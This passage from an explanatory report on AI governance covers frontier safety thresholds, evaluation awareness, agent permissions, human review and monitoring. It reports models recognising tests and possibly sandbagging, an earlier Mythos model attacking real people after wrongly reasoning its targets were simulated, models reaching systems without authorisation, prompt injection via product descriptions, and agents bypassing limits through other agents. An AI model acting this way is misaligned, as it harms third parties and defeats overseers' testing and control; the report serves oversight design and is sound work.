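Anthropic released its newest model in two forms on 9 November 2026. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos, which has more permissive safeguards. Anthropic thus restricts who can use the most dangerous abilities, and for what purpose, while leaving the model's other uses open.

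*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card. Anthropic tested for the new-weapons threshold by having teams use the model on difficult scientific problems, including one about bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage exercise said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

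Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. The low feasibility scores support this better than the time estimates do. The threshold concerns replacing a leading expert, and a team that quickly produces an unworkable plan still needs a leading expert. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but asked what score would have changed it. Without an answer, models could pass the threshold through a series of small increases, with no single release appearing to cross it.

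The decision on automated research is more doubtful. Days before, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected strongly. The estimate of 1.9 is just under the doubling that Anthropic specifies, but 3 is well over it. Anthropic can reply that capabilities do not necessarily improve as fast as research speeds up, a distinction its policy makes explicitly. But the threshold also covers a doubling that Anthropic expects and has not yet observed, so with an estimate this close, Anthropic needs to explain its decision in detail.

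Under Version 3.0, the main procedural effect of crossing that threshold would have been an outside review of the risk report if Anthropic had redacted it significantly. Crossing the threshold would not automatically have stopped the release.

Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes settings as low, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed. Anthropic had already raised its rating from "very low" to "low" in the September system card for Mythos 5.1, because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. The rating depends on the model's behaviour as well as its capabilities, so it matters whether the model behaves the same way outside tests.

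### When the model recognises the test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before release. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). OpenAI also says that its newer models can often tell when they are in a test (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026).

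Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests. By the rule of three, its rate of bad behaviour is below 0.3%, provided it behaves the same way in use. If it suspected a test in 960 of them, only 40 show how it acts when it suspects nothing, and from those alone the upper bound is 7.5%. Now suppose it suspects a test in 10% of real conversations. The upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour in use is then

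$$0.1 \times \frac{3}{960} + 0.9 \times \frac{3}{40} \approx 6.8\%$$

This is another case of the contract-summarising problem described earlier. The testers may have chosen the right tasks, but the model's suspicion that it is being tested makes the test conditions unlike those in use. More tests of the same kind would help only slowly, because 24 out of 25 would add evidence about how the model behaves when it suspects a test.

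The calculation is a worst case. A model may consider that something might be a test without believing that it is, and a suspicious model may still act normally. If the model suspects tests just as often in real use, the two conditions match. The 40 runs without suspicion may also involve easier tasks than the others. Assessors need to know how much suspicion changes behaviour.

Anthropic has tried to measure part of this by examining the model's internal activity. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, a judge found that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much behaviour changed as a result, or even in which direction. A choice shaped by suspicion could be as harmless as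 mentioning the suspicion. Testers could learn more by comparing the model's behaviour in matched versions of a scenario, with and without the details that reveal it is a test.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. In a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, the earlier Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model thinks nothing in them is real.

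XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models have behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause is improved training or awareness of being tested. Until someone settles that, good results on these tests are weaker evidence than bad ones.

Tests of ability can also be unreliable if a model recognizes that it is being tested. The model could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, and appear to be below a threshold when it is above it. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the risks it is still researching, and Anthropic acknowledges that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

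### Severe harm and ordinary failure

A model could meet every requirement in these frameworks and still get the bank's gifts policy wrong in one answer out of 20, rank job applicants unfairly, or miss a heart attack. None of these failures involves a capability near the frameworks' thresholds. Anthropic says that its policy focuses on catastrophic risks and that the company handles other concerns elsewhere.

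A system card can still help a deployer. The one for Mythos 5.2 covers honesty and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A bank that plans to let an agent read customers' emails should look at those results before it designs its own tests. It still has to test its own application because the results come from Anthropic's tasks and settings. Nor does a developer's "low" risk rating validate the application, since the rating is about catastrophic risk, not accuracy.

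### Can developers judge themselves?

Critics object that the companies write the rules, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed. The objection applies to all three frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds provisions on accountability in 12 companies' policies, but conditions for halting development plans in only eight. Even when a company sets a public goal, it can be the one that decides whether the goal has been met. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company set a goal of finding ways past its classifiers at least as well as outside bounty hunters, ran the comparison, and declared the goal complete almost three months early.

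Developers can argue that they know their models best and that a bank's validators also work for the bank. Under Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, its experts draft each risk report, separate internal reviewers criticise it, and staff can report breaches anonymously. The company's August report also includes a review by Claude, which is hardly independent because Anthropic made the model. The comparison with banks also leaves out the bank supervisor, who can examine the validators' work and act against the bank.

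Publication is a better reply. Mowshowitz could dispute the decision on automated research because Anthropic had published its threshold and its reasoning, and METR had published an estimate to compare with them. Outside testers such as AISI can also find problems that the developer missed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. He calls for laws that would require embedded evaluators, testing and auditing.

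Outsiders with that much access could check whether a company left out unfavourable results, which readers of a system card cannot do. But under the frameworks as written, they can only advise, and a company can release a model despite their objections unless a regulator such as the European Commission uses its own powers to intervene. Anthropic itself concedes much of the critics' case, since it thinks third parties should ultimately decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

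## How can an agent be approved when its actions cannot be listed in advance?

Frontier safety frameworks are about catastrophes, so a company that wants an agent for everyday work has to decide for itself whether to approve it. Suppose a company with 60 offices wants an agent to buy stationery, furniture and computer accessories. Staff file 400 requests a day. For each one, the agent searches suppliers' catalogues, compares offers and places an order. It has 20 tools, including email, a web browser and the ordering system, and takes about ten steps. If it can use any tool at any step, the number of possible sequences is

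$$20^{10} \approx 10^{13}$$

or about 10 trillion. At a thousand tests a second, trying each sequence once would take more than 300 years. That count ignores what the agent types into each tool. With 100 possible inputs per tool, there would be about $10^{33}$ sequences.

As with the loan model, validators could test a sample instead. Sampling works less well for the agent because its actions depend on what it encounters, such as an out-of-stock item or a misleading product description, and one rare sequence of actions may cause most of the harm. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) argues that tests of an agent's abilities therefore do not show whether there is enough evidence to release it within a defined operating scope.

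### Why approvals stall

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an August 2026 analysis for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues explain that under conventional risk management, assessors are expected to list a system's activities and assess each one before deployment. With a general-purpose agent, nobody can list all the activities that the assessor has to approve. Assessors withhold approval from behaviour they cannot characterise, so many agents never get past the experimental stage.

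Companies usually restrict the agent until it fits a conventional assessment. The agent can still be valuable, but its work becomes narrower and more procedural. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example from OCBC, a Singapore bank whose private banking arm uses agents to draft memos on the sources of customers' wealth. Each agent has one narrow task and starts only when a fixed workflow triggers it. People check the memos and make every decision.

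Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, but they do not report how many projects stalled, so it is hard to say how common the problem is. They suggest either approving an agent's plans instead of the agent itself, or letting the agent build up a record as an apprentice does. A company can also restrict the agent's permissions and cap the damage it can do, and the purchasing agent needs all four measures.

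### Bounding permissions instead of behaviour

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, a review of 50 papers on agent security and related engineering, compare an agent to "a partially trusted human delegate". Nobody can specify or verify in advance everything a delegate will do, so the sensible course is to limit the delegate's authority and prepare to recover from mistakes. The assessor then approves a list of permissions, much like the OCC's entries on permitted use. For the purchasing agent, the list might be:

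| System | The agent may | The agent may not |
|---|---|---|
| Staff requests | Read them | Create or edit them |
| Catalogues of 150 approved suppliers | Search them | Add a supplier |
| Ordering system | Order against an open request | Change a delivery address |
| Messages to suppliers | Ask about price and delivery on a fixed form | Write free text or attach files |
| Payments | Do nothing | Pay anyone; finance staff pay once the goods arrive |

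Suppose this leaves the agent with six tools. There are still $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, sequences of ten steps, too many for the assessor to check one by one. But in every sequence, the company will now buy only from approved suppliers, only when an employee has filed a request, and only for delivery to its own offices. Like the refund agent's payment limits, these limits hold whatever the model does, as long as ordinary software enforces them. IMDA therefore prefers blocking a tool in software to instructing the agent not to use it.

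Testers can also cover permissions far more thoroughly than behaviour. In one of IMDA's cases, the consultancy Knovel Engineering checked whether an internal agent at the property company City Developments Limited would reveal data to staff who weren't authorised to see it. Knovel used seven user accounts and four business domains, which makes only 28 combinations, but it could still test only a sample of possible conversations. In one, an employee with access to property data asked indirectly about a hotel's revenue.

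An agent can do harm with actions it has permission to take. It might order 300 chairs for someone who asked for 30, or favour a supplier because its product description contains hidden instructions to AI systems. Google and three Singapore agencies saw a milder failure when they tested an agent that fills in applications for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, it included personal details that the application did not need. Permission controls could not prevent this, because the agent was allowed to read the details and complete the form.

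An agent can also get around its permissions through other agents. If the purchasing agent cannot add a supplier, it might ask the agent that maintains supplier records to do so. Security engineers call an agent that obeys such a request a confused deputy. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at every sensitive action, because a request from another agent does not prove that anyone authorised the action.

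### Does Rice's theorem rule out judging behaviour?

McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, argues that restricting what an agent can do is more than good practice, because judging its behaviour cannot work in general. McCann, who works at the software company Mashin, gives the example of an agent with tools for email, a database and web browsing. A filter checks outgoing emails for sensitive information. The agent fetches sensitive data from the database and puts it into a web address, which the browser sends out without passing it through the filter. Another filter would close that route but might leave others open.

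The argument rests on Rice's theorem of 1953, which covers properties of what a program does rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose there were a perfect checker for the rule "this program never orders from an unapproved supplier". For any program P that places no orders, we could write a new program that runs P and then orders from an unapproved supplier. The new program breaks the rule exactly when P finishes running. The checker could therefore tell whether any such P will finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for all programs.

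Whether a program's effects comply with a policy is a property of the same kind. If an agent can write and run arbitrary code, any checker that always gives an answer must sometimes approve a program that violates the policy or reject one that complies.

A company can still use conservative checks, which reject a program unless they can show that it is safe. For example, a checker could reject any code containing an ordering command that doesn't go through the company's own ordering function. It would reject some harmless programs, such as one with a forbidden command in a line that never runs, but it would never pass a program that breaks the rule by using such a command. Companies can often tolerate these false alarms because the agent can rewrite the code and try again.

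The theorem also concerns predictions about arbitrary programs. Software that holds each order and checks whether the amount is below $200 does not have to predict anything. The theorem does not cover an agent limited to ten steps with a finite set of inputs either, because someone could in principle check every sequence. McCann acknowledges that the obstacle in that case is the number of sequences, and accepts that several imperfect layers of checking can make a system safe enough for many uses.

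McCann proposes separating computing from acting. The agent's code can only produce a structured request, such as "order item 4417, quantity 30", and a single gate either carries it out or rejects it. The gate checks only the request, not the program that produced it, so Rice's theorem does not apply. McCann has machine-checked proofs that every action in such a system passes through the gate. However, most existing agent software would need rebuilding, and the gate will enforce whatever policy it is given, even a bad one.

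In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) draw a related distinction between access control, which covers the data a system may see, and action control, which applies when it acts. Either kind of control can check that the purchasing agent's supplier is on the list or that its order is small enough, but not whether the Leeds office really needs 30 chairs.

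### Approving each plan or action

Under plan approval, an agent might propose to order 30 chairs at $95 each from one supplier, for delivery by Friday. A buyer would judge whether the chairs are needed and accept, edit or reject the proposal before the agent acts. The assessor no longer has to predict the agent's behaviour across all requests, because someone considers each one.

Plans can go out of date, however. If the supplier has only 20 chairs, the agent may look for ten more elsewhere. Software should hold any order whose supplier, quantity or price differs from the approved plan and send it back to the buyer. The buyer should judge the order itself and treat the agent's explanation with caution, since IMDA warns that a model's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions.

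Approving individual actions avoids the problem of outdated plans. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's cases, can read files freely but by default needs approval to edit them, run commands or use the network. Approval to edit lasts for one session, while approval of a command can be permanent for a project. A later command that resembles an approved one but looks suspicious needs approval again. But someone who sees one step at a time can miss what the steps add up to, for example that three $180 orders are for parts of the same $540 desk.

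#### The review load

Suppose the company requires human sign-off for any order above $200, any purchase it could not cancel or return, and the first order from any supplier. About 40 of the 400 daily requests meet this rule. The company could also review everything, but that would take much longer:

| What a person approves | Approvals a day | Time for each | Total a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 4,000 | 30 seconds | 33 hours |
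| Every plan | 400 | 3 minutes | 20 hours |
| Only orders under the sign-off rule | 40 | 3 minutes | 2 hours |

If buyers handled requests themselves at ten minutes each, they would need about 67 hours a day. Approving every one of the agent's actions would take half as long.

#### Do people scrutinise what they approve?

These figures assume that reviewers stay attentive, but Reid and colleagues warn that people come to over-trust a system that is usually right, that repeated requests wear them down until they approve by reflex, and that in time they may lose the skills to spot a mistake. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) names approval fatigue and over-trust as the distinctive weaknesses of designs that keep a person in the loop.

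After Singapore's GovTech gave its developers coding agents, it let the agents run some commands in an isolated environment without asking each time, to reduce the mental load on the people approving the commands. This suggests that the requests had become a burden, but it does not show how many bad actions people approved. Reid and colleagues call the mechanisms well studied but do not say how often reviewers miss agents' errors, so a company has to measure this itself.

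IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping, or that careful reviewers are finding few errors because the agent is good. If 1% of the agent's 400 daily plans contain a serious error, even a perfect reviewer would reject only four a day, compared with none for a careless reviewer. Response times are easier to interpret, since nobody can properly check 40 orders in ten minutes.

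The company can measure this more directly by planting known bad cases in the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch, as Reid and colleagues recommend. If it plants 60 bad orders over a month and reviewers catch 45, the catch rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 84%. At that rate, review would cut a 1% error rate to about 0.25%, provided that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. The company can then find the workload at which the catch rate starts to fall, and slow the agent down or add reviewers before the queue reaches that level.

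### Widening autonomy in stages

The sign-off rule leaves 360 orders a day that nobody checks beforehand. The company could gain some confidence in them by reviewing every order at first, then gradually removing the review as evidence builds up.

IMDA recommends rolling agents out gradually, starting with trained users, safer tools or less important systems. GovTech first gave two coding assistants only to its own staff in October 2025, for use on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. During that phase it built the logging and controls it would need later. It is now extending access to other agencies, with contractors to follow. The drug company MSD sorts agents into five levels of agency. Those at the lowest levels get a light review, while those at the highest must wait for software that enforces policy as the agent runs.

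For the purchasing agent, the stages might be:

| Stage | Orders allowed without approval | Criterion for promotion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No serious errors in 300 randomly chosen orders of up to $200 |
| 2 | Up to $200 | No serious errors in 300 randomly chosen orders of $200 to $1,000 |
| 3 | Up to $1,000 | None; this is the final stage |

At every stage, a person must approve any purchase the company cannot reverse and any first order from a supplier. Experienced buyers check the sampled orders for serious errors, such as the wrong goods, a duplicate order, or a price far above the best offer. If they find none in a sample of 300, the error rate is below 1% by the rule of three. At the second stage, that would mean at most 3.6 bad orders a day, worth up to $720.

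The two samples must be separate because a good record on staplers is little evidence of how the agent will handle laptops. The company must also count all errors in the agent's original proposals, including those a buyer later corrected. Otherwise, careful supervision in the first stage would make a poor agent look ready for the next stage.

A less obvious mistake is to promote the agent after any unbroken run of 300 good orders. An agent that fails on 1% of orders has only a 5% chance of passing a single test of 300. But if the count restarts after each error, the agent will complete such a run after about 1,940 orders on average, which takes less than six days at 360 orders a day. The company should choose the sample in advance and, after a failure, find and fix the cause before testing again.

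Nobody has yet shown that staged approval works better than a single thorough assessment. Syed and colleagues propose a six-phase lifecycle in which an agent must pass a decision gate at each phase, with requirements that depend on the risk, but they acknowledge that it has not been validated empirically. Staging does let the company collect evidence from real requests, which it did not have before launch. However, this evidence only covers the agent's past behavior, and it loses much of its value if the supplier replaces the underlying model.

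### Limits on spending, time and reversibility

Even at the final stage, the agent may do something that no sample contained. The company can prepare for this with caps like the refund agent's and with automatic suspension:

| Limit | Setting | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $30,000 a day on unapproved orders | The agent stops until its owner restarts it |
| Time | 30 minutes and 40 tool calls per request | A buyer takes over the request |
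| Reversibility | Only goods the company can cancel or return | A person decides |
| Blocked actions | Three in an hour | Software suspends the agent and withdraws its credentials |

If the 360 small orders average $60, normal spending is about $21,600 a day, so the $30,000 daily limit leaves some room for busy days. If a fault made the agent order far too much and nobody restarted it without checking, the loss would stop at $30,000. If a less obvious fault took three days to find, the company could have spent at most $90,000 on unwanted goods. If it could return 80% of them for a full refund, it would lose at most $18,000.

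The agent must not be able to raise its own limits. Terminal 3, a data privacy company described in IMDA's framework, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director caps the bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks anything above that. Suspending an agent must also suspend any agents it has started. Reid and colleagues warn that these can otherwise keep running unseen, and recommend giving each agent an expiry time as a backstop.

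A spending cap does not limit what an agent reveals, and an action that seems reversible can have effects that cannot be undone. Dayos, a software company, lets an agent handle 60% of its internal IT tickets without an engineer because it considers them low in severity and fully reversible. These include requests for system access. The company can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but it cannot recover what somebody copied in the meantime. Engineers must approve the agent's fixes for another 30%, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

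There is little evidence on how well automatic suspension works in practice. Chen and colleagues found that research on agent security is relatively mature on attacks but weak on deployment controls and on revoking permissions. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) reports that, in simulations, a system with suspension triggers and automatic withdrawal of credentials cut incidents by 56–63% compared with no governance. The researchers assumed the probability of each event and the rate of detection, so the results show how much such controls could help if they worked as assumed.

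### Singapore's framework for agentic AI

Singapore has combined these methods in national guidance, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. Josephine Teo launched it in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

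The framework has four parts:

1. *Assess and bound the risks upfront.* An organisation considers how bad a failure would be, which depends on matters such as the agent's access to sensitive data and whether its actions are reversible. It also considers how likely a failure is, which depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and exposure to outside systems. It then limits the agent's tools, autonomy and reach.
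2. *Make humans meaningfully accountable.* The organisation divides responsibility among its leaders, product teams, security staff and users, and settles its suppliers' obligations by contract. People approve high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and the organisation audits how well they do it.
3. *Implement technical controls and processes.* Before release, testers check whether the agent completes tasks, follows policy, calls the right tools in the right order and copes with errors. They examine the whole workflow as well as the result. After release, the organisation expands use gradually, keeps monitoring, and reviews significant changes.
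4. *Enable end-user responsibility.* Users learn what the agent can do, what data it uses and whom to contact if it fails. Staff who work with agents also get training, partly so that they can still do the job if the agent is unavailable.

The framework separates an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how far it decides its own steps). An assessor can reduce either one, so an organisation does not have to restrict every agent to procedural work. The purchasing agent could plan freely with six tools, or use all 20 under a fixed procedure with approval at each step.

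IMDA sets no numerical threshold for how much evidence is enough. It accepts that some risk will remain and leaves each organisation to decide whether that risk is tolerable. The company cases show that the methods are practical, but they mostly describe the controls and give little information on how many errors got through. They would be more useful to an assessor if companies also published their rejection rates and failures.

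### Who answers for the agent?

Reid and colleagues raise an objection to their own comparison with apprentices and employees. Nobody can sanction an AI system or hold it answerable for its actions, so it would not be accountable in the way a person is. The threat of dismissal or liability does not deter an agent, just as the threat of losing a licence does not deter medical software.

The difference matters most when nobody is watching. A human buyer with authority to spend $1,000 knows that an auditor might discover a kickback years later, and has a job and a reputation to lose. An employer trusts the buyer partly for that reason. With the purchasing agent, the company can rely only on the agent's record and the controls, so it should keep the daily cap and the random checks at the final stage, even if it would relax them for a trusted employee.

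The company can suspend or repair every copy of an agent at once, which gives it more complete control than it has when disciplining a workforce. But every copy also has the same faults, so a single fault could affect all 60 offices on the same morning.

People can still be sanctioned. IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable. It recommends tying each agent's identity to a supervising agent, person or department, and, as a rule of thumb, that nobody give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Accountability creates a useful incentive only if the accountable person controls what went wrong. The manager who set the purchasing agent's permissions, spending cap and promotion criterion has that control. But a reviewer with 400 plans to approve in a day doesn't control the workload, so blaming them for an error they missed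 because of it would leave the cause unchanged.

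## What should monitoring look for when use is open-ended?

A company can check its purchasing agent's orders because it knows what every order is for. A bank that gives all its staff a general assistant doesn't know what they will do with it, so it has to start its monitoring by finding out how they use it.

The bank can monitor the loan model almost entirely through defaults. The model has only one use, and twelve months of defaults show how well it predicts. They also measure the money lost on loans it misjudged, which is most of the harm it can do apart from treating applicants unfairly. For the general assistant, the bank has to ask separately what people use it for, whether it does those things well, and whether it causes harm, because work done well can still be prohibited or harmful. For example, the assistant might accurately summarize a borrower's accounts when the bank has prohibited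 that use, or produce a convincing fake invoice that harms somebody.

Practitioners have no agreed method for answering these questions. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report known as AI 800-4, draws on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The workshop participants included about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. One participant said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Others asked for standards, vetted tools, and somewhere to report incidents. The report records what people said, so it can't show how common each gap is.

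### Finding out what people use it for

Suppose the bank's staff have 40,000 conversations with the assistant each month. Nobody can read them all, and a list of expected uses would miss the unexpected ones. Anthropic built a system called Clio to solve this problem for its Claude models. *Clio* (2024) describes how it groups conversations without any list of categories, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of Clio's privacy, sets out the safeguards. The main steps are:

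1. A language model reads each conversation and writes short notes on it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out personal details.
2. Another model converts one of these notes into an embedding, so that conversations about similar tasks get similar numbers.
3. Software groups the conversations by k-means clustering. It picks a number of centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
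4. The software removes small clusters, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations.
5. A language model summarises each remaining cluster, and another grades the summary from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy.

Clio also arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. An analyst can start at "Writing assistance" and go down to a cluster about writing a dark comedy without opening anyone's conversation. For the bank, the hierarchy would break up the "everything else" category that an operational profile leaves unexplained.

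Small clusters are the least reliable. Suppose customers ask for legal advice in 100 of the bank's 40,000 conversations, and the software wrongly adds 0.5% of the others to the legal-advice cluster. That adds about 200 conversations, so two-thirds of the cluster has nothing to do with legal advice. Analysts can measure such errors by running invented conversations on known topics through the system. They should also read some of the real conversations in a small cluster before acting on it.

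The purpose of a conversation often can't be determined from its text, and this limitation is harder to fix. Rao and colleagues note that Clio cannot "definitively determine user intentions behind a request". The lending officer and the colleague preparing a training session pasted in the same accounts and asked the same question, so their conversations would land in the same cluster. The bank would learn that staff are analysing borrowers' accounts, but would have to ask them why.

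The bank also cannot use a developer's usage figures in place of its own. Rao and colleagues note that Clio's developers warn that its patterns may not apply to systems with different abilities and users. They also report that staff with an authorised tool may still use personal accounts for some questions, which the employer's logs will not show.

#### From a new cluster to a new test

Discovering a use helps only if somebody acts on it. Suppose monitoring finds a cluster of 800 conversations about summarising contracts, 2% of the month's total. Someone should compare this use with the bank's declaration of permitted uses and rate its risks. If the use is harmless, the bank can add it to the declaration. If staff rely on the summaries when they sign contracts, the bank should suspend the use or require a lawyer's review while validators test it.

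The cluster gives the validators real requests from which to draw test cases, and it shows what share of the traffic those requests make up. The validators had neither before launch, and neither did the testers in the earlier contract example.

The bank should decide beforehand which clusters trigger a review. A size threshold alone would be a mistake, because 30 conversations about declining loans may matter more than 3,000 about farewell cards. The population stability index that banks use for loan applicants can track the shares of known clusters, but it is undefined for a new cluster because the formula divides by the expected share, which is zero.

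### Checking whether the work is good

Once the bank knows the uses, it can have people read a random sample of conversations, much as the FDA suggests for medical devices. Suppose reviewers read 500, and the assistant has a fault that affects one conversation in 1,000. The chance that the sample contains at least one instance is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{500} \approx 39\%$$

The review is therefore more likely than not to miss a fault that occurs about 40 times a month. If reviewers notice only three-quarters of the instances they read, the chance of finding at least one drops to 31%. To have a 95% chance of including an instance, the bank would need to review about 3,000 conversations. At five minutes each, that would take 250 hours, compared with 42 hours for 500.

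If the bank instead reviewed 500 every month, it would reach 95% after six months, by which time the fault would have occurred about 240 times. That may be acceptable if the fault is clumsy wording, but hardly if it is wrong advice about sanctions.

Clustering can make reviewers more likely to find a fault in the same number of hours. Suppose the fault occurs only with contracts and affects 40 of the 800 contract conversations, or 5%. A sample of 100 contract conversations then has a 99.4% chance of including at least one with the fault. This gain depends on knowing which cluster to check. If the bank had 50 clusters of equal size and reviewed ten conversations from each, the chance would be back to 40%. Reviewers should therefore concentrate on new uses and those where mistakes are costly, and keep a smaller random sample for everything else.

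#### Model judges and users' corrections

A model judge can grade all 40,000 conversations, but people still have to measure its error rates by grading conversations themselves, as in validation before release. Those rates may not hold for a new use. A judge that experts checked on questions about the gifts policy might be poor at spotting a missing clause in a contract. The judge may still help people decide where to look. If the share of contract answers it flags rises from 4% to 9% in a week, they can investigate what changed.

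Rao and colleagues report that live systems have few reliable reference answers, because correct labels often arrive late, cost too much or never exist. Workshop participants also asked how to combine human grading with model judges as systems grow. It makes sense to have the model judge review a wide range of outputs while experts grade new uses and a random sample of the outputs the judge passed.

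Users' corrections are cheaper, but they are a biased sample of the assistant's errors. One workshop participant expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys and only unhappy users to answer them. Users also report only the errors they notice. If the assistant wrongly refuses 50 questions and gets the rule wrong in 50 others, staff might complain about 20 of the refusals, which are obvious, but only 2 of the wrong rules. Refusals would then look ten times as common as wrong rules, even though the two are equally common.

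Edits can be more informative than complaints. If staff delete the same sentence from every draft letter, the sentence is probably wrong or unwanted. An unedited draft is harder to interpret, since it may have needed no changes or the employee may not have read it.

### Looking for rare harm

Serious harm is usually much rarer than poor work, so random reading finds little of it and developers rely on automated monitors. Suppose a large service handles a million interactions a day, 100 of them harmful. Its monitor has 90% sensitivity, so it flags 90 of the 100. It also flags 1% of harmless interactions, which comes to about 10,000. The probability that a flagged interaction is really harmful is

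$$\frac{0.9 \times 100}{0.9 \times 100 + 0.01 \times 999{,}900} \approx 0.9\%$$

Only about one alert in 112 is real. The monitor is fairly accurate, but harmless interactions outnumber harmful ones by nearly 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Reviewers would need about 500 hours a day to read the alerts at three minutes each, and would probably start dismissing them without thinking.

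Tiered review puts a slower, more careful check between the monitor and the people. In the table, the second check is a more capable model that keeps 90% of the real alerts and 2% of the false ones:

| Design | Real cases reaching a person | False alarms reaching a person | Reading time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 90 | 10,000 | 504 hours |
| Monitor, then second check | 81 | 200 | 14 hours |
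| More sensitive monitor, then second check | 89 | 1,000 | 54 hours |

The second check removes most false alarms but also discards nine real cases. It cannot catch the ten that the monitor missed, because they never reach it. To catch those, the service has to make the monitor more sensitive and accept more false alarms. In the last row, the monitor catches 99% of harmful interactions but flags 5% of harmless ones.

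These figures are optimistic if both checks make the same mistakes. The monitor and the second model may both flag a chemistry teacher's question about poisons for the same reason. If the second check kept 20% of false alarms instead of 2%, the middle design would send people 2,000 of them, and reading the alerts would take about 104 hours.

#### A search through 481 million transcripts

Anthropic ran a tiered search of its own records in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

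Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the agentic search used for that scan missed a set of transcripts with internet access. In August, while gathering records for METR, staff found that set, which contained a fourth incident from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple first stage flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

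A random sample of 500 from the 481 million transcripts would have had about a 1 in 240,000 chance of including any of the four. Having people read all the escalated transcripts would also have been impractical, taking more than 150,000 hours at one a minute.

The search is weaker evidence that no other incidents exist. It caught all four known cases, but a search that catches only 47% of incidents would catch all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew what those cases looked like when it designed the search. Planting invented incidents of other kinds among the transcripts would test the search better.

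Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a future real-time classifier. If a model aggressively probed its test environment, tried to escape it or unexpectedly got internet access, the classifier would block the action, end the task and alert a person. This would prevent harm that a later search could only discover. But a false alarm would stop legitimate work, so automatic blocking suits narrowly defined, serious actions better than vague suspicions.

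Some harms don't show up in any single interaction. If an assistant ranks women's CVs slightly lower, each ranking may look reasonable, and only a comparison across many applicants reveals the bias. Rao and colleagues describe the same problem with incident reports when harm is spread over thousands of people. Monitors also have to look across requests to spot a dangerous project split into harmless pieces.

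### Chat tools in veterans' hospitals

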